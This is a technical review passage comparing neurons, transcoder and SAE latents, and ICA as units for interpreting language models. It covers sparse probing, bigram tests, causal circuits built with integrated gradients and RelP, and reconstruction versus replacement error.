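| Model | Transcoder latents per layer | AUC, k = 1 | AUC, k = 16 | Tasks won at k = 1 (neurons / transcoder / ties) |
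|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 0.883 / 0.843 | 0.925 / 0.911 | 79 / 15 / 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 0.883 / 0.839 | 0.925 / 0.910 | 80 / 15 / 18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 0.877 / 0.849 | 0.919 / 0.907 | 70 / 18 / 25 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 164,000 | 0.876 / 0.829 | 0.921 / 0.900 | 83 / 13 / 17 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 164,000 | 0.864 / 0.819 | 0.909 / 0.890 | 79 / 15 / 19 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 164,000 | 0.837 / 0.785 | 0.886 / 0.859 | 80 / 15 / 18 |
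| Gemma 3 1B | 16,000 | 0.855 / 0.811 | 0.902 / 0.879 | 82 / 12 / 19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,000 | 0.872 / 0.802 | 0.913 / 0.882 | 87 / 8 / 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,000 | 0.861 / 0.817 | 0.906 / 0.887 | 83 / 6 / 24 |

Neurons score higher than transcoder latents in every row, by 0.03 to 0.07 with one unit and by 0.01 to 0.03 with 16, even though most of the transcoders have many more units to choose from. In a second, slightly different set of averages in the same paper, the smallest gap is 0.011, on Llama 3.1 8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer by its test score, which inflates the results for both kinds of unit.

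It is less clear whether these neurons were sparse, because the paper describes them as top-k neurons in the main text but as dense in the caption to one set of results. This could make a large difference to the scores. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark on Gemma 2 2B, all neurons together scored slightly below a transcoder in sparse probing, while the top ten per token scored far below it.

AUC can also reward dense units for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Imagine a latent that is active on 60% of World articles and never on any other article. It ranks those 60% correctly, but it is zero on the remaining 40% and on all the negative examples, so those comparisons are ties and count as half:

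0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

A hypothetical neuron that is active to some degree on every article, with a bell-shaped spread of values, and averages 1.5 standard deviations higher on World articles would have an AUC of about 0.86. This is higher than the latent's AUC, even though the latent is active only on World articles. The neurons' lead in the table therefore shows that single neurons carry a lot of information about these concepts, but not that they represent the concepts more cleanly than latents do.

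### The bigram test

The tasks on which transcoders did beat neurons were consistently about bigrams, here meaning two-word phrases such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test. From a billion tokens of web text, they kept 11,614 phrases that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough counterexamples. They then selected the 1,500 phrases with the highest pointwise mutual information,

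log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

which is high when words a and b occur together far more often than chance would predict.

Each phrase had 1,600 positive and 1,600 negative examples. For "social security", half of the negatives would contain "security" without "social" before it, and the other half "social" without "security" after it. A unit that responds to only one of the words therefore can't fully separate the positives from the negatives.

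Shabalin and Piotrowski probed the first six layers. For each bigram, they also found the passage of ordinary web text that most strongly activated the best single unit. If the unit represents the bigram, that passage should contain it. The AUC ranges below run from the lowest to the highest layer average.

| Units | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Strongest passage contains the bigram |
|---|---|---|---|
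| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, routed neurons | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, other neurons | 0.723–0.873 | 0.895–0.987 | 0.9% |

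The paper's main text reports a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons and contrasts it with their near-zero match rate. But the detailed results suggest that this AUC comes from probes that use about eight neurons, while the match rate is for a single neuron. On Gemma 3 4B, single neurons have a mean AUC below 0.9 in every layer. The contrast remains, but it is smaller than the main text implies.

The advantage of transcoders also depends on how they were trained. A Matryoshka transcoder is trained to predict the layer's output both from its whole dictionary and from only the first part, with the cut-off changing during training. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder had a similar AUC to the Matryoshka version, but only 2.6% of the passages that activated its latents most strongly contained the bigram. A wide dictionary is evidently not enough to produce clean bigram latents.

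Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. Each layer has 128 routed experts of 704 neurons, about 90,000 neurons in total, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. The extra neurons may leave more room for specialised ones, which would explain the 20.1%. The "other neurons" are presumably those of the shared expert, which processes every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this evidence preliminary, and the two models also differ in other ways.

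Even the 75.6% figure doesn't establish that Gemma 3 4B has a feature for each phrase. Common phrases are patterns in the text, so a transcoder may benefit from having latents for them whether or not the model represents them as units. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure how far the original model represents these features.

### How a probe can succeed with the wrong unit

A test set in which half the examples are positive hides how rare a concept is. Some phrases in the bigram test occur only about three times per million tokens. A neuron that is active on 95% of such a phrase's occurrences and on 5% of all other tokens would separate balanced examples very well. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, it would be active about three times on the phrase and 50,000 times on other tokens, and its strongest activation could easily be on one of those other tokens.

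Correlations in the labelled data can also mislead, for latents as much as for neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. It was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Another latent identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782, though its description referred to strings of numbers.

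A unit may also cover only part of a concept. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64 and it was not active on the French phrase at all, so it tracked the English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

Sparse probing is therefore better at finding candidate units than at confirming what they mean. Checking the passages that activate a unit most strongly catches some errors, but a neuron can fail this test even if it represents the concept, because its strongest activations may reflect only one of its several meanings.

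### ICA on the same tasks

Liu and Han used eight standard probing datasets from SAEBench to compare ICA with other ways of decomposing the residual stream. They tested two layers in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They split each ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative unit, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did with neurons, and averaged activations over all tokens in each text.

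ICA was competitive with public SAEs on all three models. It consistently beat PCA, and it also beat ITDA, a method that builds a sparse dictionary with very little training. The results are only available as curves, so the differences are hard to quantify. Since PCA and ICA both have at most d components, ICA's lead over PCA supports the idea that the shape of a distribution is a better guide to concepts than its variance.

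ICA's smaller number of units doesn't by itself explain why it does well against SAEs in sparse probing. Liu and Han tested this explanation on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by restricting Matryoshka SAEs to smaller parts of their dictionaries, and these smaller SAEs scored below ICA.

However, averaging over tokens may help ICA. Liu and Han found that, in a sentence about a bank, ICA components responded across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE latents mostly peaked on one token or a short span. A unit that responds to many words in an article has a steadier average than one that responds to a single word. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes, which use only the last token, might rank the two methods differently.

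### Removing one class and sparing the others

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether an analyst can remove a concept by deleting a few units. For AG News, the researchers train one probe for each topic. They then set the N units most associated with the World topic to zero, rebuild the activation vector and run all the probes again. With a good set of units, this lowers the World probe's accuracy without affecting the other probes.

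For example, deleting ten units might lower the World probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the accuracy of the Sports, Business and Science probes by 2, 6 and 1 points. The unintended drops average 3 points, so the score for World is 20 − 3 = 17 points. The benchmark averages these scores over all classes.

On all three of their models, Liu and Han found that ICA outperformed public SAEs when N was small or moderate. Deleting a few ICA components damaged the target probe and had little effect on the others. As N grew, the SAEs caught up with ICA and could overtake it. On their project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, Liu and Han attribute this to ICA's small number of components. By N = 500, much of the ICA basis has been deleted, so damage to the other classes is hard to avoid.

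Deleting the same number of units, N, removes a much larger share of the ICA units than of the SAE latents. GPT-2 Small has 768 residual-stream dimensions, which give at most 1,536 ICA units after the split by sign, so deleting 500 removes about a third of them. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, 500 is about 3%. The crossover therefore arises partly because the comparison counts units instead of measuring how much of the activation vector an edit removes.

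The small-N result deserves little weight on its own, since Chanin found that this benchmark, at its standard setting, barely tracks dictionary quality. Liu and Han also advise against interpreting the result in isolation. Their experiment compared only ICA and SAEs, without a PCA baseline. Neither of their benchmark comparisons includes neurons, and their sites differ from Shabalin and Piotrowski's, so the two studies can't be combined to rank ICA against neurons.

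### Changing one attribute of an entity

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes a model's output by editing its units. A typical edit starts with a prompt about Paris and replaces the values of the units chosen for "country" with their values from a prompt about Tokyo. The output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Placing Paris in Japan counts towards the cause score (called causality in Ye and colleagues' results), and keeping French counts towards the isolation score.

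An analyst needs both scores because each is easy to maximise alone. An edit that does nothing has an isolation score of 1 and a cause score of 0, and replacing the entire representation roughly reverses these scores. If the overall score is the average of the two, both useless edits score about 0.5. Ye and colleagues' edits had cause scores near zero, which means they had almost no effect, so the SAE's lead on isolation is weak evidence about which units are better.

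Huang and colleagues compared PCA, SAEs and several supervised methods on Llama 2 7B, and a supervised method that used attribute labels to find its directions did best. This result and the success of logistic regression on Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks both show that a direction fitted to a particular concept usually beats units fitted without labels. But a supervised direction covers only the concept someone labelled, and it doesn't divide the rest of the layer into units.

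More recent versions of the test mostly compare SAEs with one another. *SAEBench* (2025) uses RAVEL as one of its tests of more than 200 SAEs, which cover seven designs. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, Matryoshka SAEs do best on RAVEL at L0 values between 20 and 200. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs on whitened activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One configuration scored 0.698 on cause and 0.736 on isolation, for an overall score of 0.717. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar score, 0.720, for ordinary SAEs at the same layer. Whitening therefore brought no obvious gain, though the two studies trained their SAEs differently.

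An SAE that preserves a model's predictions doesn't necessarily allow clean edits either. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) examined SAEs trained to preserve the model's final predictions, either alone or in addition to reconstructing a single vector. These SAEs preserved predictions about as well as others but scored notably lower on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation.

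In a related experiment, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) found that SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating geographic facts in GPT-2 Small, according to Kantamneni and colleagues. The result covers only one small model and one kind of knowledge, and it applies to MLP neurons only if the comparison used MLP activations.

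## Evidence from causal circuits

A targeted edit changes a few units and checks one attribute. A circuit hypothesis is more ambitious, because it attributes a whole behaviour to a small set of units and the connections between them. If it is correct, the behaviour should survive when researchers disable everything else.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are single units, such as neurons or latents, and its edges carry influence from one node to another. A neuron counts as a separate node at each token position, so a circuit with 200 nodes may contain fewer than 200 different neurons.

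The usual way to disable a node is mean ablation, in which researchers replace the node's activation with its average over a dataset. They measure the behaviour with a number m. For subject–verb agreement, m is a logit difference: the score the model gives to the correct verb form minus the score it gives to the other form. The calculation needs four versions of m, each averaged over the test sentences:

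- m(M), with the whole model M intact
- m(C), after ablating every node outside the circuit C
- m(M∖C), after ablating only the circuit
- m(∅), after ablating every node

The two standard measures are

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose that after "The parents", a model gives "are" a logit of 14 and "is" a logit of 10, so m(M) = 4. Ablating every node reduces the difference to 0.5. Keeping only the circuit gives 3.7, and ablating only the circuit gives 0.7. Then

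faithfulness = (3.7 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.91

completeness = (0.7 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.06

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Completeness detects backup routes. If other neurons can do the same job, a circuit may be highly faithful even though removing it barely changes the model's output.

### The subject–verb agreement benchmark

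Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025) and provided the benchmark that later studies reused. The benchmark has four sets of sentences, each with a fixed template. Every sentence has a counterfactual partner in which one noun changes between singular and plural, so the correct verb changes too.

| Structure | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
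| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

Work of this kind reinforced the belief that neurons make poor circuit nodes, but the "neurons" in these comparisons were usually coordinates of the MLP output. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) did test MLP neurons against cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. However, Arora and colleagues note that it selected neurons by how active they were, not by how much they influenced the output; a very active neuron can be irrelevant to the task.

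### Choosing the nodes: integrated gradients and RelP

A model has too many nodes for researchers to test every combination. Instead, they estimate each node's influence on m, called its attribution score, and keep the k nodes with the highest scores. A poor attribution method selects the wrong nodes, which makes circuits look larger than they need to be.

The simplest score is the node's change in activation times the gradient of m, but this fails when the effect levels off. Suppose m rises by 1 for each unit of activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. The node's activation is 0 on the counterfactual sentence and 4 on the original. The gradient at 4 is zero, so the score is zero, even though moving the activation from 0 to 4 raises m by 2.

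Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the way. The version that Marks and colleagues introduced works as follows:

1. Record the node's activation v₀ on the counterfactual sentence and v₁ on the original.
2. Run the original sentence with the node set to several values between v₀ and v₁, and compute the gradient of m at each one.
3. Average these gradients and multiply by v₁ − v₀.

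In the example, the gradient is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the other half, so its average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 4 gives the correct effect of 2. But the method needs a backward pass for every step (Arora and colleagues used ten), and earlier work found it noisy on deep models.

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs one backward pass. It runs the model normally on the way forward, then computes gradients as if the nonlinear parts were simpler:

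- The scale that each normalisation step divides by counts as a constant.
- The attention weights count as constants, so the gradient flows only through the values that attention copies between tokens.
- SiLU(g) equals g times a factor s between 0 and 1, and s counts as a constant.
- The gradient through the product in a gated MLP is halved.

The node's score is again v₁ − v₀ times the gradient. The halving prevents double counting, so the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. For a neuron with g = 3 and u = 2, s is about 0.95 and the activation is s × g × u, or about 5.7. Multiplying either g or u by its gradient also gives 5.7. Without the halving, the two inputs would therefore receive twice the neuron's credit between them, and the total would double again at every MLP along a path.

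These simplifications affect only the choice of nodes. Arora and colleagues measure faithfulness and completeness on the original model, so a bad approximation can't inflate the result.

They also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025). One of its metrics measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. Across five tasks with Llama 3.1, RelP and edge attribution patching, a simpler gradient method, both averaged 0.08. Two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16, and random selection averaged 0.74. The nodes in this test are whole attention heads and MLPs, so the results support RelP as an attribution method but are not evidence that neurons are better units than latents.

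### How the site changes the size of a circuit

Arora and colleagues ran the agreement benchmark on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four tasks, they selected nodes using 300 sentence pairs and tested the circuit on 40 others. They compared raw coordinates at four sites (MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream) with latents from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with eight latents for each dimension of the vectors they reconstruct.

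With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. This removed most of the apparent advantage of SAE latents, though neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap, and circuits of about 200 neurons were then nearly perfectly faithful and complete.

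The hundredfold difference is the best controlled of these results, because almost nothing changes except the coordinates. Both kinds of circuit use the same attribution method and have the same m(M). They also have the same m(∅), because the down-projection is linear and setting every neuron to its mean therefore sets the MLP output to its mean.

The number of available nodes does not explain the difference either. Arora and colleagues found a similar factor in Gemma 2 2B, where circuits of output coordinates are 100 times larger than circuits of neurons, even though each layer has 9,216 neurons and only 2,304 output coordinates.

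The distribution of entries in a neuron's down column helps explain this. If the entries look like draws from a Gaussian, retaining 90% of the column's squared length takes about the 1,000 largest of its 2,304 coordinates. One node in a neuron circuit can therefore become hundreds of nodes in a circuit of output coordinates.

The attribution scores are consistent with this. Scores for neurons had a wider spread and more extreme values than scores for output coordinates, so the top few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The highest-scoring neurons were distributed fairly evenly across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

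### Unpaired sentences and other models

Outside a benchmark, sentences often have no counterfactual partner, so Arora and colleagues repeated the selection using only the original sentences, with zero in place of v₀. A node's score is then its activation times the gradient. Under integrated gradients, neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP reduced the number of neurons further. The same ordering held when they ablated nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their mean.

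However, the test sentences still came from the four templates, and the evaluation still compared the original verb with the counterfactual one. The experiment shows that the selection works without sentence pairs, but doesn't show that it works on ordinary text.

The Gemma 2 results are slightly less favourable to neurons. Arora and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model, and with 16,000 for the 9B model. They describe neuron circuits as approaching the SAE circuits and remaining competitive with them, which is a weaker result than equal performance. SAE width made little difference.

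### What the near-tie covers

The SAEs in the main comparison reconstruct MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream. None was trained on the MLP activations, and the comparison did not include a transcoder. Neurons were therefore compared only with latents at other sites, and it remains unknown whether a dictionary of the MLP activations would give even smaller circuits than the neurons do.

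The evaluation also helps SAE circuits by treating the SAE's reconstruction error as an additional node, which can join the circuit if its attribution score is high enough. This node counts as one unit, even though it is an entire vector with no description. Without it, the SAE circuits might have been less faithful or needed more latents.

The attribution method RelP greatly improved the neuron circuits, slightly improved those from SAEs on the MLP output, and didn't improve those from residual-stream SAEs. A method better suited to latents might restore their advantage over neurons.

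Faithfulness also measures only the contribution of the type of node under study. In a neuron circuit, only MLP neurons are ablated and the attention layers still run. The 200 neurons recover nearly all of the MLPs' contribution to the verb choice, but attention can still carry information about the noun. Ablating the whole residual stream removes far more, so a faithfulness of 0.9 under that ablation is not equivalent to 0.9 for a neuron circuit.

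The templates may make neurons look better than they would on ordinary text. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, HTTP requests and Korean behaves like a plural neuron on a dataset that contains no HTTP requests or Korean. So a neuron can be an efficient causal unit for one task and still be polysemantic.

Finally, 200 nodes are only part of a circuit, which also includes the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, their best method needed about 100,000 edges, too many for anyone to read in a diagram, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

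### From a small circuit to a readable one

Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have". The high-scoring neurons were in plausible positions. Those at the subject were mostly in middle layers and represented whether the noun was plural, while those at the last word before the verb were in late layers and represented the verb's form.

The automated descriptions were often less helpful. For one neuron that mattered at the subject, the description of its positive activations mentioned words for "qualities or categories", but when Arora and colleagues read the examples, they found plural nouns in several languages. The description of the highest-scoring neuron in the list mentioned occurrences of "it" and "may". The neuron's strongest negative examples included Russian nouns and pronouns, and Arora and colleagues interpreted it as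 a neuron for singular nouns and third-person pronouns.

Arora and colleagues' main case study uses questions that require two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model must get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) had traced this kind of reasoning with cross-layer transcoders, and Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They attributed the sum of the five highest logits to individual neurons and kept those that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total, but also excluded 12 neurons by hand.

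From the 257 neurons that remained for the Dallas question, the researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

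Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group was also enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state for most questions in a dataset of 50. This is strong evidence that a single neuron can play an understandable causal role.

The steering result is weaker evidence that the circuit as a whole is understandable. The 23 neurons make up 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because they had clear descriptions. Steering them shows that they influence the answer, but not how much the other 234 contribute. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

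An exploratory forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, found a similar mismatch in Gemma 2 2B. It ranked neurons by the change in their activation between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient. Transferring the activation change of a single late-layer neuron raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4%. In another experiment, changing the top 100 neurons shifted the target logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. High-ranking neurons were often easier to interpret than average, but many were still polysemantic. The post describes about 20 hours of work on one model and a few kinds of prompts, so it is mainly one more independent example.

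Arithmetic allows a more direct comparison between neurons and transcoder latents. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a 16-dimensional subspace of the MLP output. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same selection rule to the roughly 131,000 latents of a Llama Scope transcoder and found 87. Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%, and removing the 87 latents reduced it to 30.6%. Neurons are therefore the more compact units for this behaviour, but they had an advantage because the latents had to match a subspace defined by the neurons.

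### Attribution graphs made of neurons

An attribution graph is a circuit for a single prompt. It shows the active units, their direct influence on each other and their influence on the predicted token. If the units don't fully reproduce a layer's output, error nodes represent the remainder. Shabalin and Piotrowski used RelP to build one version of these graphs with sign-split top-k neurons and another with transcoder latents.

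The comparison of the graphs used replacement score, which is roughly the share of influence on the output that travels through the units rather than through error nodes. The test used 30 short passages in which the model correctly predicts a rare word. With between 10 and 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. With all neurons included, the score is exactly 1, because nothing is left over for the error nodes.

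This result is compatible with the near-tie on subject–verb agreement because the two tests measure different things. Arora and colleagues looked for the few neurons that matter to one contrast, such as "are" against "is". A replacement score also depends on how much of the remaining computation the active units cover, and the cut-off in a top-k graph discards many small activations that add up. The same study also judged replacements for the layer in other ways. Neurons had lower replacement error than transcoders after a small trained correction, and in late layers they matched the MLP's derivatives at least as well.

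Shabalin and Piotrowski's case study shows that an incomplete graph can still be useful. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B sometimes produces distressed replies when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. The researchers extracted a direction in the residual stream that separates these replies from calmer ones, added it to a short prompt, and traced which neurons it influenced, finding about 100 candidates at each of four token positions. They then used a language model to review the examples that activate each neuron most strongly and the words it promotes, and kept 41 neurons that seemed related to emotion.

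To test these neurons, the researchers multiplied their down columns by −4. The average distress rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9 out of 10, and the share of conversations rated 5 or higher fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on two general benchmarks were unchanged to three decimal places. Since the language model had filtered the neurons by meaning, the result suggests that readable neurons were involved. It doesn't show that they mattered most, which would require making the same edit to 41 other candidates from the graph for comparison.

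### Do the same units recur?

A circuit that explains one example may not explain another. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, two sets of science questions, and indirect object identification, in which the model must name the person who receives something.

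For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these selections. They then measured three properties:

- Reuse is the share of an example's selected units that also belong to the task circuit.
- Necessity is how much more accuracy falls after ablating the task circuit than after ablating a random set of the same size, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.
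- The specificity gap is how much more a task suffers from the loss of its own circuit than from the loss of another task's circuit.

Circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs had high reuse, with a median of 89% under a version of integrated gradients and 78% under RelP. But they were hardly specific to a task, with average specificity gaps of 0.7 and 5.4 percentage points respectively. Median reuse for neurons was only about 4% with either method, while their average specificity gap was 29.4 points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with RelP. The neurons that did recur were causally important for most tasks.

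Li and Subramani also tested SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, using a residual-stream SAE after each layer, each with 16,000 latents and an L0 close to 100. The table gives averages over the six tasks, with the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

| Unit | Units in the model | Reuse | Specificity gap | Units in a task circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 234 | 91% or more on every task | −0.2% | Tens |
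| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| SAE latents | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Latents were more consistent than neurons on average, mostly because of addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. The two scored similarly on necessity and specificity. If superposition were the main reason neuron circuits vary between examples, latents should recur much more often than neurons, but with these SAEs they generally didn't. Wider SAEs with 65,000 latents didn't increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

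Much of the latents' tenfold advantage in circuit size follows from the selection rule. For neurons, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all 239,616, or about 24,000. For latents, they took 10% of only those whose activation differed between the original and the counterfactual input, leaving about 1,100 to 3,100 per example. The latent circuits therefore started out roughly 8 to 22 times smaller. The experiment shows that 226 latents can have about the same effect as 2,242 neurons, but it doesn't show that an analyst needs all 2,242 neurons.

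The large selections also help reconcile the low reuse of neurons with the small agreement circuits. A selection of 24,000 neurons is more than 100 times larger than the circuit that Arora and colleagues found. If only a few hundred neurons matter to a task, most of the others will have small scores, and their ranking can easily change between examples. The agreement sentences also resemble each other much more than the science questions do. Low reuse in Li and Subramani's test is therefore compatible with a small, stable core of neurons, but doesn't establish that one exists.

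Some behaviours may have no such core. In indirect object identification, ablating the 256 latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, and ablating the shared neurons didn't reduce accuracy either. Ablating the latents selected separately for each example reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, and that the latents that pick out the name differ between examples.

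The choice of attribution method also affects which neurons are included in a circuit. For the same model and task, the circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an average overlap of 0.16 (the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share just over a quarter of their neurons. Both methods can find a set of neurons that affects the task, but before assigning a role to a particular neuron, an analyst should check whether the other method also selects it.

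## Reconstruction error, replacement error and the cost of each unit

A circuit includes only the units that matter to one behaviour. An analyst who replaces a whole MLP with a sparse set of units also needs to know how far the substitute's output is from the MLP's, and how much that difference changes the model's predictions. A substitute can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### How FVU and KL can disagree

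Reconstruction error compares vectors. Let y be the MLP output on a token, ŷ the approximation and ȳ the mean of y over many tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²,

where E is the average over tokens. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an approximation that always returns the mean. A value above 1 is worse than ignoring the input altogether.

Replacement error compares predictions. The analyst puts ŷ in place of y and runs the rest of the model. If P is the original model's distribution over the next token and Q is the distribution after the swap, the KL divergence is

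KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)],

averaged over many positions. It is 0 when the swap leaves the predictions unchanged.

Suppose an output has two coordinates. The first is +3 or −3 and the second is +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, so the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. The first coordinate has no effect on later layers. When the second is +1, the model gives two possible next words probabilities of 88% and 12%, and when it is −1, these probabilities are reversed.

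| What the approximation keeps | FVU | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate only | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| The second coordinate only | 0.9 | 0 |
| The second coordinate and half of the first | 0.225 | 0 |

The approximation with the lowest fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the only one that damages the predictions. Adding half of the first coordinate to the second cuts FVU by three quarters and has no effect on KL divergence.

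Dunefsky and colleagues instead measured replacement error by the increase in loss. Loss compares predictions with the actual text, so it can miss changes that KL detects. For example, a model might give the correct word a probability of 0.8 in one passage and 0.2 in another, with the rest on a single wrong word. If the replacement swaps these two probabilities, the average loss stays the same, but KL is 0.83 nats in both passages.

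Shabalin and Piotrowski want a replacement model to explain behaviour on its own and to respond to perturbations as the original does. KL on ordinary text doesn't test the response to perturbations, and rare failures barely change its average. For a phrase that occurs three times per million tokens, an extra 5 nats of KL at each occurrence would raise the average by only 0.000015 nats.

### What each set of units leaves out

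FVU and KL are both zero when all the neurons or a complete rotation are used. To reach zero, ICA as Liu and Han fit it also needs each vector's original length, which is one extra number per token.

Error appears when the analyst keeps only k units. PCA gives the lowest squared error for one fixed set of k directions, but a sparse code can choose different units at each token. Suppose the data has 100 perpendicular directions, all equally common, and each token uses exactly one of them with strength +1 or −1. One principal component then explains 1% of the variance, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.99. A sparse code that picks the right direction for each token has an FVU of 0. If every token instead lay along a single line at an equal angle to all 100 directions, PCA would need only one component to reconstruct the data exactly, while the sparse code would need all 100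 directions.

At equal L0, a wider dictionary has more freedom to fit the vector because it has more possible sets of active units. At an L0 of 47, specifying which units are active takes about 14 bits per unit with 262,144 latents and about 10 bits per unit with 20,480 sign-split neurons.

Even with all their latents, SAEs and transcoders can leave large errors in attribution graphs. For nine public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski report median replacement scores between 0.40 and 0.66, so between 34% and 60% of the influence on the output passed through error nodes. Among the Gemma 3 transcoders, the score fell from 0.62 for the 1B model to 0.49 for the 27B model. They class the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name, which helps explain how neurons can have lower replacement scores than some transcoders but also lower KL.

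A public dictionary can also look far worse than it is if the analyst runs it incorrectly. The release of one skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B doesn't state its activation function. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an FVU of 0.15 when they ran it with TopK and 0.99 with ReLU.

### Pruned neurons with a trained correction

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) compared neurons with transcoders on both errors. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, neurons gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and error on both FVU and KL. But when the paper's largest cross-layer transcoder replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. Replacing all layers at once is a harder test than replacing one, because later substitutes receive inputs that earlier ones have altered.

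Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed the neurons' disadvantage on Gemma 3 4B. When they kept the top k neurons and changed nothing else, KL was high and FVU was above 1. They suspect Gemma 3's extra normalisation step, and a short calculation shows how it could have this effect. Pruning shortens the output vector, but normalisation stretches it back to a standard length. If the pruned and full vectors both end up with length L and have a cosine similarity of c, the squared error is

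2L²(1 − c).

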